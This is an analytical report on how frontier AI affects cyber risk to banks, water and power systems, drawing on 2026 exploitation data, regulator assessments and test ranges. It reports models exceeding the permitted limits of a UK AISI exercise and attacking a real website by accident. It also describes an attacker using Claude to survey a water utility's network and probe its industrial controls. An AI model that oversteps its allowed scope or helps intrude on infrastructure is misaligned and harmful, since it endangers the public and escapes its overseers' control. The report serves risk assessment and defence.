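In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found a third case, in which attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios mentions the attack only in passing and gives little detail about what people still had to do or how much harm resulted. But the case shows that not all such attacks now run through an AI company that could notice them and close the attackers' accounts.

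Google's evidence covers many attackers but is less specific. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a summary of Google's May 2026 findings, says that attackers were using AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities, avoid detection and orchestrate attacks autonomously, with notable activity by groups linked to China and North Korea. In September, Google's researchers said it was "possible" that attackers were using AI to turn announced flaws into exploits quickly. Some headlines about AI fuelling exploitation imply a stronger claim.

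Agents also reached real systems by accident. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models attacked a real website during tests in July because of a setup mistake at the testing company Irregular. It also reported that models from OpenAI and another developer exceeded the permitted limits of a UK AISI exercise. These incidents show that models can break into poorly protected real systems without anyone intending it, but they are weak evidence of how often criminals succeed.

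In all the cases with known details, the attackers got in mostly through familiar weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski list unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and conclude that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". Their conclusion still fits the recorded attacks, but relying on it for planning has become risky because GPT-6 Astra has since found new flaws in current products and broken into Zero Energy.

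### Why damage has not risen as fast as discovery

Exploitation has risen by between a tenth and two-thirds, depending on the count, but there is no recorded evidence that damage has grown as fast as the number of flaws or the skill of the models. Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for the next few years.

Poor attribution is the weakest of them. Investigators can usually see what an attacker did to a network, but can't easily tell whether a person or a model chose each step. Anthropic knew about the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its own service to do the work. So AI has almost certainly played a part in more attacks than the known cases. But VulnCheck and CISA list exploited flaws whether or not AI was involved, and a bank notices stolen money even if it doesn't know how the thief wrote the exploit. Poor attribution can therefore hide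 AI's role much more easily than it can hide the damage. Espionage is the exception, because a successful intruder may remain undetected for years.

Slow adoption explains more, because criminals who can already get in through old flaws and stolen passwords gain little from a model that discovers new ones. They may also be short of people to move stolen money. A third of newly exploited flaws were in website software, which is consistent with slow adoption since it suggests that many attackers still look for large numbers of easy targets. But adoption can change quickly, particularly when one group can automate work for others.

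Defenders have also made gains. They did most of the searching that led to the increase in CVE entries, and once a company finds and repairs a flaw itself, attackers can no longer save it for later. If this is having an effect, attackers should be relying less on flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and Garrity's data provide some support for that. In 2025, 29% of 884 newly exploited flaws had evidence of exploitation by the day they were published, or about 128 per half-year. In the first half of 2026, the figure was 23% of 495, or 116. That is a slight fall, even though the total number of newly exploited flaws rose.

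Google's researchers likewise attribute the growth in exploitation to attackers quickly using known flaws, not to a surge in zero-days. In an earlier review, Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days among the flaws disclosed in 2025, and its total for exploited flaws that year was 127. If the two counts are comparable, zero-days made up about 70% of exploited flaws before the recent growth in attacks on known ones. Finding flaws first thus seems to have helped defenders, but attackers can study every published patch, so the benefit depends on users installing patches in time.

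Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code, which would leave defenders with a smaller, more manageable stream of new flaws. That may take a while, though, since new vulnerabilities were still turning up in the autumn even in curl's heavily scanned code.

The damage may still be coming, and this is the explanation that should worry banks and utilities most. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, and Garrity says it is still too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up. By 5 December, Microsoft's October flaws had been public for only 53 days. If the median delay of 80 days before first use applies to them, attackers had not yet started using more than half of the flaws they will eventually exploit from that release.

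Attackers also get access to the most capable models after a delay. Most of the detailed exploitation data stop in June or August 2026, before any open-weight model had matched Mythos 5, and the best closed models then had safeguards or were limited to certain users. The records therefore mostly cover what attackers did with older or weaker AI, and can't rule out a large effect from the models attackers gained access to in November.

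Exploitation will rise if the explanation is slow adoption or delay, but it need not if defenders have made a lasting gain. The flaws published in autumn 2026 will be a good test. If attackers have used an unusually large number of them by spring 2027, and especially if more of those attacks came within a month of publication, the low share in early 2026 was a lag. If the number stays near the usual 200 per half-year even though anyone can download a capable model, the case for a lasting defensive gain will be much stronger.

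## Banks and the financial system

Most attacks on a bank cost that bank money and leave other banks unharmed. A few could do far more damage, because banks pay one another all day, use many of the same suppliers and depend on customers trusting that their balances are correct. Financial authorities worry most about these rarer attacks, and tests of AI models' hacking ability cover only the early stages of such an attack.

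### From a break-in to a loss of confidence

An attack on a bank's systems can interrupt a service or corrupt data. If the bank only loses a service, such as the ability to send payments, its records are still correct and it can catch up once the system works again. But if an intruder alters account balances for three weeks before anyone notices, last night's backup contains false balances too, and the bank has to work out which of those weeks' transactions really happened. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, describes recovery as being able to trust identities, data and transaction records again, as well as getting the service running.

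An attack on one bank can leave others short of cash because its payments stop arriving. Suppose a large bank normally sends $10 billion a day and receives $10 billion. If an attack stops it from sending but not from receiving, by evening it holds $10 billion that other banks had expected to use. Those banks then have to borrow, sell assets or delay their own payments, and the delayed payments leave still more banks short.

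In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, modelled how a cyberattack on one bank could affect others. If any one of the five most active US banks couldn't send payments, the effects would reach 38% of the payment network on average. If banks then hoarded cash because they didn't know what was happening, the missing payments could exceed 2.5 times the country's daily GDP.

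According to *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (International Monetary Fund, 2026), extreme losses from cyberattacks could make it hard for a bank to borrow and raise doubts about whether it is solvent. If several banks rush to sell assets for cash, prices fall and other holders of those assets lose money too.

Customers may also withdraw money from a sound bank if they can't tell whether its records are right. Historical evidence is limited, but the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 found modest but fairly persistent withdrawals from smaller US banks after cyberattacks, and no significant bank run.

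Shared suppliers can cause outages at many banks at once. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of a week-long outage in any year. If the causes are unrelated, about one bank has an outage each year, and the chance that 20 do in the same year is practically zero. If the outages all come from one shared supplier with a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still one bank per year, but about once a century all 100 banks stop in the same week. A formula that assumes a fixed cost per outage gives the same expected loss in both cases. But 100 simultaneous outages would do much more than 100 times the damage of one, because customers would have no working bank to use.

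The IMF staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shared software from shared providers. An attacker who finds a flaw in a program used by many banks still has to break into each bank, whereas a single break-in at a cloud company they all rely on can stop them all. Banks may not know that they share a provider. According to the DFSA paper, banks with different direct suppliers can still depend on the same infrastructure or identity services further down the chain.

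### What past incidents and severe scenarios cost

A systemic cyber event is an incident that disrupts many institutions at once or damages confidence in the whole financial system. Theft from one bank rarely does either. In February 2016, thieves who had hacked Bangladesh's central bank tried to move almost $1 billion out of its account in New York and stole $81 million. The loss was very large for one institution, but payments elsewhere continued.

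Outages can have wider effects even without an attacker. Adrian and colleagues point to technical failures in the eurozone's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and in Britain's system for large payments in 2023, both of which spilled over into core markets. The costliest example came from a supplier, the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update disabled computers around the world in July 2024. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) cites estimates that this cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. That total covers many industries, and the incident did not start a financial crisis.

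The IMF's 2024 report found that most direct cyber losses reported by companies were around $0.5 million, but that extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. A loss of that size could ruin a small bank, but the largest US banks earn several times as much in a year. Theft and repair costs alone are therefore unlikely to bring down a major bank. The danger comes from missed payments and the reactions of everyone who deals with the bank.

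Estimates that include such effects are far larger and much less certain. In October 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Because the result depends so heavily on the assumed severity, it is better evidence of how much the world economy could lose than of how much a bank should expect to lose.

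Britain's latest National Risk Register includes a scenario in which attackers overwrite the data on hard drives in financial infrastructure, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their balances might withdraw money on a large scale.

The ESRB wrote three scenarios about frontier AI. In the mildest, criminals attack smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms. One bank fails, several crypto firms go bankrupt, and worried customers move their deposits to larger banks. In another, foreign intelligence services gain a hidden presence in most large EU banks within three months, but payments continue normally. In the worst, a state attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading false information, then leaks its AI model so that criminals can attack too.

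That worst case assumes that the attacker has a frontier model and EU institutions have nothing comparable. This was reasonable when the ESRB stopped collecting data on 1 June 2026. An open-weight model has since matched Claude Mythos 5, so European defenders are more likely to have such a model than the scenario assumes, but far more attackers can have one too.

### What the authorities have concluded

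Financial authorities broadly agree that frontier AI has increased cyber risk, but only some base this view on tests. The ESRB used AISI's results on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, while the spring 2026 models could finish it. The ESRB concluded that systemic cyber risk had risen structurally and that there was no fully effective way to contain it.

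Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, used the same range and AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time on the expert-level tasks, and GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time. The researchers work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, but wrote in their own names. They concluded more cautiously that costs "may favour attackers", because a defender must protect every system while an attacker needs only one way in.

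They also estimated that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models, although cheap models such as DeepSeek's were too weak to finish one at the time. GPT-6.2 Astra has since completed a harder range, Zero Energy, at a median cost of $168.

Adrian and colleagues also cite benchmark scores, but warn supervisors not to rely on them too heavily, because saturated tests no longer show how capable the newest models are.

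Other warnings rest more on judgement. In May 2026 the UK's finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said in a joint statement that models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at higher speed and lower cost (Muvija M and Abdulla, 2026, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*). The test results at the time supported this for many isolated tasks, but not for whole attacks, which even Mythos Preview often failed to complete.

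The most prominent warning came at the end of August from Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and governor of the Bank of England. In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, he called cyber risk the "most immediate concern" raised by frontier AI. According to the summary in FSB (2026), the letter advises financial firms to make sure they can recover and that their critical technology suppliers are resilient. The Record reports that Bailey also asked firms to prepare for disruption at several of them at once, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. This advice is sensible even if AI turns out to be less dangerous than feared.

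*When machines attack*, a BIS paper from September, says the window between discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation had shrunk "from weeks to minutes", as quoted in News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026). That may be true of the fastest cases, but the median delay in VulnCheck's data for early 2026 was 80 days. The BIS paper also cites CrowdStrike's finding that AI-enabled attacks rose 89% in 2025. Adrian and colleagues describe the same figure as growth in activity by attackers who use AI, which could include attacks in which AI only wrote a convincing email.

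| Published in 2026 | Source | Evidence on AI capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | IMF | Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview |
| May | Joint British statement, in Muvija M and Abdulla | Comparison with a skilled practitioner |
| June | Adrian and colleagues | Benchmark scores and AISI's range |
| July | ESRB | AISI's range |
| July | Aldasoro and colleagues | AISI's range and isolated tasks |
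| August | FSB chair's letter | Mainly judgement |
| September | *When machines attack*, in News Wire | Claims about speed and CrowdStrike's figures |
| November | Reserve Bank of New Zealand, in News Wire | BIS research |

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) lists three factors that the risk to the financial system depends on: how fast AI capability grows, how far it spreads to malicious users and how well firms adapt. The committee expects the risk of a systemic cyber event to rise materially if firms and their main suppliers fail to keep up. UK Finance (2026), a trade body for banks, notes that the Bank's July stability report also drew on AISI's tests.

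Since that meeting, AI models' hacking ability has grown and spread in ways that favour attackers, but there is much less public evidence on how well firms have adapted. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, concludes that cyber and operational risks "have risen significantly" and names AI agents and open-weight models as areas of rapid growth. It also says the UK's financial system has been resilient so far.

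New Zealand's central bank reached a similar view in November. According to News Wire, the bank considered the financial system resilient and found recent incidents at payment and settlement systems "within expected levels". The country's four largest banks also passed a stress test that combined a cyber event with an oil price shock, a 6% fall in GDP and sharp falls in property prices. The result is good evidence that they could absorb the losses, but weaker evidence that they could restore corrupted records, because a bank can't reconstruct its ledger with capital.

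In the assessments described here, none of these authorities gives a date or probability for a systemic event. The ESRB offers its scenarios "without any implied likelihood". That is defensible, because there is no past event of this kind from which to estimate a frequency, but it leaves banks without a probability to weigh against the cost of precautions. The ESRB comes closest to giving a timetable when it says that attackers will have the advantage in the short to medium term and defenders later. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) quotes the ESRB as expecting the models to strengthen resilience "eventually".

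All of these assessments came before AISI announced the Zero Energy results on 1 December, so the published test results they relied on are already out of date.

### Why AI could bring a systemic event closer

AI would shorten the expected time to a systemic event by making one more likely in any given year. If, hypothetically, the chance were 1% a year, it would be about 3% over three years. If AI tripled the yearly chance, the three-year chance would be about 9%. In this example, AI greatly increases the risk, but three years without a systemic event is still by far the most likely outcome.

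Old systems are one reason to expect the risk to banks to rise. The ESRB points out that many were not designed with security in mind, which makes them hard to protect now. Until recently, banks were partly protected because few attackers understood old programming languages. But Adrian and colleagues warn that AI can find flaws in legacy and specialised code that human attackers struggle to read.

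The IMF, by contrast, counts closed, industry-specific financial software as a temporary safeguard because it is harder to target than open-source software. Both views can be right, because an attacker usually can't download a bank's own payment program and study it for months, as one can with open-source code. But the attacker may get into the bank through an ordinary browser, server or remote-access product, and once inside, might be able to copy the bank's own software and have a model examine it.

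Automation also makes it easier to attack many institutions at the same time. A human team can handle only a few complex intrusions at once. If 100 banks' networks were like Zero Energy, running GPT-6.2 Astra once against each would cost about $17,000. Real banks have security teams, and many attempts would fail, but an attacker who wants to cause a panic may not need all of them to succeed.

Supervisors require banks to test changes to critical systems before installing them, which limits how fast banks can patch. If attackers can turn a patch into an exploit before the testing is done, the bank is exposed even if no one has made a mistake. The ESRB calls this period an "unpatchable" window.

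Patching in a hurry is also risky. The Bank of England judged that patching could itself become a source of systemic operational risk, through errors and outages. If each urgent change to a bank's core systems had a 0.1% chance of causing a serious outage, the chance of at least one outage in a year would be 18% with 200 changes and 63% with 1,000. The CrowdStrike failure shows that a bad update from a shared supplier can cause outages at thousands of organisations at once. By adding to the pressure to patch quickly, AI could therefore help to cause a systemic event even if no attacker breaks in.

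Banks face a similar choice when they find an intruder. They can investigate first, which gives the intruder more time, or let software shut systems down immediately, which may stop payments. According to the DFSA paper, defensive actions that protect one institution can worsen disruption when many institutions take them together. For example, if 20 banks disconnect from a payment network because they suspect an attack on it, each bank is safer, but their customers' payments stop just as they would have in a successful attack.

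Individual banks also have too little incentive to look for flaws in the software they share, as Aldasoro and colleagues explain. Suppose finding and fixing one such flaw would cost $10 million and save each of 50 banks $2 million in expected losses. The work would save the banks $100 million in total, but no single bank would gain by paying for it alone. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports a related call for European authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

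Smaller banks are less able to defend themselves than large ones. The ESRB notes that much of the cost of defence, such as specialist staff and security software, is fixed, which makes it harder for a small institution to afford. According to Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings*, banks in the United States, Europe and Japan have been repairing flaws that AI found, but smaller banks rely on information from larger ones. A single small bank's failure would rarely be systemic, but the use of one outside provider by many small banks is a more serious concern.

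### What protects the banks

Banks use several layers of protection, and an attacker must get past each one. Suppose an attack has to beat four independent controls and has a 30% chance against each. It succeeds 0.8% of the time. If a better model raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds 13% of the time, 16 times as often. Layers keep the absolute risk low, but it can still grow quickly when AI improves against all of them.

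Controls that AI hardly affects are therefore especially valuable. If one of the four controls still stops 70% of attacks, the success rate rises only to 6.5%. An offline backup may be one such control, because an intruder can't alter a disconnected copy. A rule that an employee must confirm large transfers through a separate channel may be another, though a convincing AI imitation of a colleague's voice could weaken it. In the Bangladesh theft, most of the attempted transfers failed even though the thieves controlled the central bank's computers.

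A security team can also remove an intruder before the attack is complete, but it now has less time to do so. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that attackers took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others. Most attacks CrowdStrike detected used no malicious software and followed authorised routes, which makes an intruder look like an ordinary employee. Adrian and colleagues recommend dividing networks into separate sections to limit how far a break-in can spread. This is sound advice, although Zero Energy had separate sections and the Astra models still reached the protected one.

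Some recovery rules, which limit the damage when prevention fails, will arrive late. New Zealand's operational resilience standard, which will require banks to identify critical operations and limit disruption to them, takes effect in 2028, News Wire reports. The Bank of England will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Open-weight models could match GPT-6 Astra by spring 2027, so attackers may have that capability before banks can act on the test results. Banks can act earlier, and supervisors in both countries have asked them to.

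Early access to defensive models should also help, but access has been uneven across banks. Anthropic's Project Glasswing included some large financial firms. The ESRB complained that providers at first left out EU institutions, which later lost access to Anthropic's latest models under the temporary US export controls. This is a reason for banks not to depend on one foreign company's model for their defences.

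No cyberattack has yet caused a systemic financial crisis, which is evidence against alarm but can't rule out a fairly high risk. With an 11% chance of such a crisis each year, 25 years without one would still happen about one time in 20. Almost all of the record also comes from before attackers had the models of 2026. The ESRB adds that the system has stayed stable partly because successful attacks were rare, seldom overlapped and took a lot of resources to coordinate, all of which automation could change.

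Serious incidents have become more common outside finance. Oakes noted in a speech at a banking conference that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recorded more than 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. Most of that increase came before the large jumps in AI capability, so it is a poor measure of AI's effect, but it suggests that risk was already rising.

Banks' best protection may be that criminals want them to keep working, since a thief needs functioning payments to move stolen money and a ransomware gang needs a victim that can pay. Governments in a conflict are the most likely to attack the whole system on purpose, and the strongest of them could probably do serious damage without AI. The ESRB's worst scenario involves a state with second-tier cyber skills, which has the motive but used to lack the ability. AI probably raises the risk of a deliberate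 systemic attack mainly by giving such states that ability. It probably raises the risk of accidental systemic disruption mainly by enabling more criminals to damage a shared supplier without meaning to stop the banks that use it.

### The steps that tests have reached

The evidence of AI hacking capability is strongest for the early stages of an attack. Frontier models can build exploits for common software, move through a network and take control of a protected section of it. An intruder with that control could plausibly shut systems down or delete data without knowing much about banking. Stealing a large sum is harder, because the attacker has to send payments that look genuine and then get the money out. Capability tests are therefore better evidence about the risk of a destructive outage at one bank than about the risk of large thefts.

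The published tests leave gaps even in the evidence about outages. AISI's cyber ranges contained no payment system or bank ledger, and nobody was monitoring the alarms. The published tests also don't measure whether a model can corrupt records unnoticed for weeks or attack many institutions at once. They give more direct evidence about shared suppliers, because those companies use the same kinds of software and networks as everyone else. A supplier might also be easier to break into than the banks it serves.

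An attacker's hacking ability has little effect on what happens after payments stop. Whether other banks hoard cash or customers withdraw their savings depends on how much liquid money banks hold, how quickly they restore services and what people believe. Adrian and colleagues note that AI-generated false information could worsen volatility during a crisis, but an attacker doesn't need a frontier hacking model for that. Central banks can lend to banks that are short of cash, although a loan doesn't help a bank that can't establish who owns what.

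Evidence on these later steps will have to come from exercises with real institutions. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England, besides its 2027 stress test, is preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate their response to several cyber incidents at once. A useful exercise would include a case that money alone can't solve, in which several banks lose the same supplier and at least one can't trust its records.

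## Power, water and other critical infrastructure

An attack on a bank mostly affects records and payments. At a power station or waterworks, computers also control pumps, valves and circuit breakers, so an intruder who reaches those computers could do physical harm. This is usually harder than breaking into an office network, but the equipment is also harder to repair.

### How control systems differ from office computers

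Plant owners often keep industrial controllers for decades, compared with a few years for a typical office computer, because replacing a controller can mean retesting all the machinery around it. A company can restart an office computer overnight to install a patch, but many plants run day and night and can install patches only during planned maintenance, perhaps once or twice a year. A flaw may therefore remain unpatched long after the manufacturer has released a fix.

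Engineers also protect plants against accidents, and these protections limit what an intruder can do with a dangerous command. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the computer does, and many plants have a separate safety system that shuts down a process when it leaves its safe range.

To get around them, an attacker has to understand the particular plant. Opening the same type of valve might do nothing at one site and flood a basement at another, depending on the pipework. A model can learn general engineering and read manufacturers' manuals, but it has probably never seen a given plant's drawings. It might find them on the operator's office network, which is one reason office break-ins matter even when the plant's controls are on a separate network.

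Attacks on controls can also be hard to spot. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) explains that an attack may consist entirely of commands the equipment accepts in normal use. Software that looks for malicious programs would find nothing, so the operator has to notice that the wrong person gave the command.

### Getting in, stopping the service and damaging equipment

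News reports use "attack on infrastructure" for three very different outcomes. The first is a breach of a utility's office network, where an intruder can steal customer records or lock staff out of the billing system while the water keeps flowing. The second is a loss of water service, for which the intruder has to reach the controls or worry the operator enough to shut the system down. The third is damaged equipment, which requires harmful commands that neither people nor safety systems stop in time. Damage can also take far longer to repair, since workers may restart a pump within hours but wait months for a large custom-built part.

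| Outcome | Closest test of AI | Recent case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching the office network | Zero Energy: GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | Monterrey water utility, January 2026, with AI |
| Stopping the service | Cooling Tower: newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 | Braham, Minnesota, July 2026 |
| Physical damage | None of the tests described so far | French supermarkets, October 2026 |

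The test evidence is therefore strongest for the least harmful outcome. But attackers don't have to start in the office network. In Minnesota, they directly targeted the equipment that runs the pumps, according to TechRadar. A model's skill at crossing a large office network is irrelevant when the controller is connected to the internet.

### An AI-assisted break-in at a water utility

The clearest published case of an attacker using AI against a utility comes from Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an unknown attacker who used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. One victim was the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility.

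The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude survey it. Within hours, Claude identified a server that linked the office to industrial equipment and classified it as a valuable target because it might lead to the plant's controls. Claude then tried to log in and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. Claude supplied the idea and the background knowledge, so AI can turn an ordinary data thief into a threat to a plant. Dragos examined more than 350 files, mostly programs the models had written, and estimated that AI had also cut the time to develop such tools from days or weeks to hours.

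But the methods were all publicly known, and Dragos concluded that current models add no new abilities specific to industrial systems. It also said that some public discussion had exaggerated the danger of AI disrupting infrastructure on its own. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial reason to recommend monitoring, but not to play down the threat. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, likewise judged that such attacks were "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated", though it expects AI to let more attackers target control systems.

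The failed login is weak evidence about what models can do in late 2026. The break-in happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GPT-6 Astra has since found and exploited new flaws in current products. Such flaws might let an attacker bypass a login page. The case is better evidence that a barrier between the office network and the plant can hold even when the office network has been compromised.

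Investigators know so much about the Monterrey attack only because they recovered the attacker's files, and other cases may have gone unnoticed. These could include AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or transport operators, though none of the sources cited here documents a comparable one.

### What attackers have done by simpler means

Attackers have recently disrupted water systems and damaged food stores with no known help from AI. Stengle and Tucker (2026) report that hackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, a pump at the treatment plant stopped. According to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, crews took the plant offline, asked residents to save water and drew on a storage tank. Within a couple of hours, they took manual control of the pump and restored the flow.

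The larger city of Plymouth found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. It disconnected them and ran the sites by hand, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The attackers also reached beyond Minnesota. The FBI said water and wastewater utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

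US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible for the attack on Minnesota water facilities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Four days before the attack, CISA had warned that hackers linked to Iran were breaking into internet-connected industrial controllers. The weakness was therefore public knowledge, but a small town had very little time to act on the warning.

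The damage was greater in France. Cluley reports in *Iranian hackers turned up the heat on French supermarket freezers, says France* that attackers interfered with refrigeration at about 700 shops on the night of 11 October, starting at least 15 fires. The attacks caused tens of millions of euros of damage, or roughly €30,000 to €140,000 per shop. By early November, similar attacks had hit at least 11 other European countries.

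France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the October attack and called it the first large-scale cyber sabotage on its territory, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). The culprit remains disputed, as two Russia-aligned groups claimed responsibility and Romania's cybersecurity director did not suspect a state. DomainTools Investigations called the method "trivial" and within reach of almost anyone.

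The attackers needed little knowledge of each site, because many shops use similar refrigeration equipment. Attackers also changed the settings of cold stores at three French blood service facilities, but a cheap monitoring system, separate from the main controls, saved the stock.

These attacks required so little skill that AI could hardly have reduced it, but AI could reduce the labour of finding exposed sites, working out what each one controls and dealing with hundreds of them at once. That would raise the number of attempts in the expected-loss formula more than the damage per success. AI might also weaken the protection that comes from differences between sites. If a model can quickly work out how an unfamiliar plant operates, as Claude began to do in Monterrey, attackers could move on from identical refrigerators to sites that each work differently.

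Attacks on a national grid have been much harder. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that Britain and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's FSB intelligence service for a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. According to the NCSC, the attack could have cut power to 500,000 people. As with attacks on banks, AI would probably help such a skilled service less than it would help a weaker state.

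### How large a grid attack could be

The Polish attack would still have been tiny next to GovAI's catastrophic scenario, a week-long blackout for about 100 million Americans that would be some 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. One simple way to compare blackouts is

disruption = people without power × days without power.

The GovAI scenario amounts to 700 million person-days of disruption. One ten-thousandth of that is 70,000 person-days, or 280,000 people losing power for six hours. If the Polish attack had cut off power to 500,000 people for six hours, it would have caused 125,000 person-days. That would have been the worst cyberattack on a grid so far, but it would take 5,600 such attacks to match the scenario.

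The assumed length of the blackout matters as much as the number of people. When an attacker only switches equipment off, engineers can often switch it back on the same day. Keeping 100 million people without power for a week would probably require damaging machinery at many sites, or repeatedly undoing the repairs. No published test has shown that AI can do either. The scenario can therefore help estimate how much a precaution would be worth if it prevented the worst case, but not how likely that case is.

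Person-days also don't show who loses power or how long each outage lasts. A six-hour cut is a nuisance in most homes but can be fatal for someone who depends on medical equipment. Long blackouts do more damage per day than short ones because backup generators run out of fuel and water pumps stop.

### What the security agencies expect

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the June statement in which the Five Eyes cyber security agencies gave a timeline of months, addressed leaders in all industries and called cyber resilience central to keeping operations running. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, was among the six agency heads who endorsed it, according to SecurityBrief US. Uren takes the statement to mean that the agencies no longer believe they can keep powerful hacking models out of hostile hands.

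In June the head of the NCSC said it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI to target known flaws in old technology in Britain's critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. The agency's annual review in November said a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware was also highly likely by 2028, Martin reports. The agency considered China probably the best equipped to conduct AI-powered attacks on infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

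Both predictions are probably right, but they would be easy to fulfill. A ransomware attack could lock up a power company's billing system without cutting off anyone's electricity, and the Monterrey attacker had already used AI to break into a utility. The predictions are much weaker evidence that AI will cause a blackout by 2028.

Serious cyber incidents in Britain have so far not increased as AI capability has risen. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, compared with more than 200 the year before. Unless the agency changed its criteria, that is a fall of more than half. The count covers all sectors, not only critical infrastructure. It ended just before GPT-6 Astra came out, so it doesn't rule out a later rise.

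The NCSC reports more AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributes their low cost largely to freely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers used only known weaknesses. The agency has thus seen AI make ordinary attacks cheaper, but has not reported AI defeating well-protected plants.

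After the Zero Energy results in December, the NCSC said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British organisations' networks, especially those that don't meet its security standards. It added that organisations could probably detect such attacks, and that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. That judgement concerns office networks, since Zero Energy had no industrial controls.

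According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC advises operators to start by removing internet access from everything that doesn't need it. It also advises them to replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and until then to assume that someone may already have broken in. For a utility, disconnecting a controller from the internet is often more practical than patching it within hours, because the plant can keep running, but staff may have to drive to a remote pumping station to change a setting.

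CISA's July warning about internet-connected controllers did not depend on AI, and it may have been the agency's most useful advice to water utilities in 2026. In April, the agency also shared a guide on detecting and responding to break-ins at industrial sites, according to WaterISAC.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures between 12 and 17 November showed how much disruption can happen without an attacker. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes most of them.

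| Date | Organisation | What failed | Reported cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools | Hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Network, leading to a nationwide halt to departures | Malfunction |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Company systems, delaying flights | Not given |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments, delaying transfers | Software bug |
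| 17 November | Apple | App Store, music and support services | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Website and app sign-ins | Technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Internal network for classified information | Patching |

The US government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The organisations said they had no evidence of a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure.

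The NSA's outage nevertheless had an indirect link to AI. In October, researchers using AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, which led to urgent calls for updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, did not come back up after the resulting patches.

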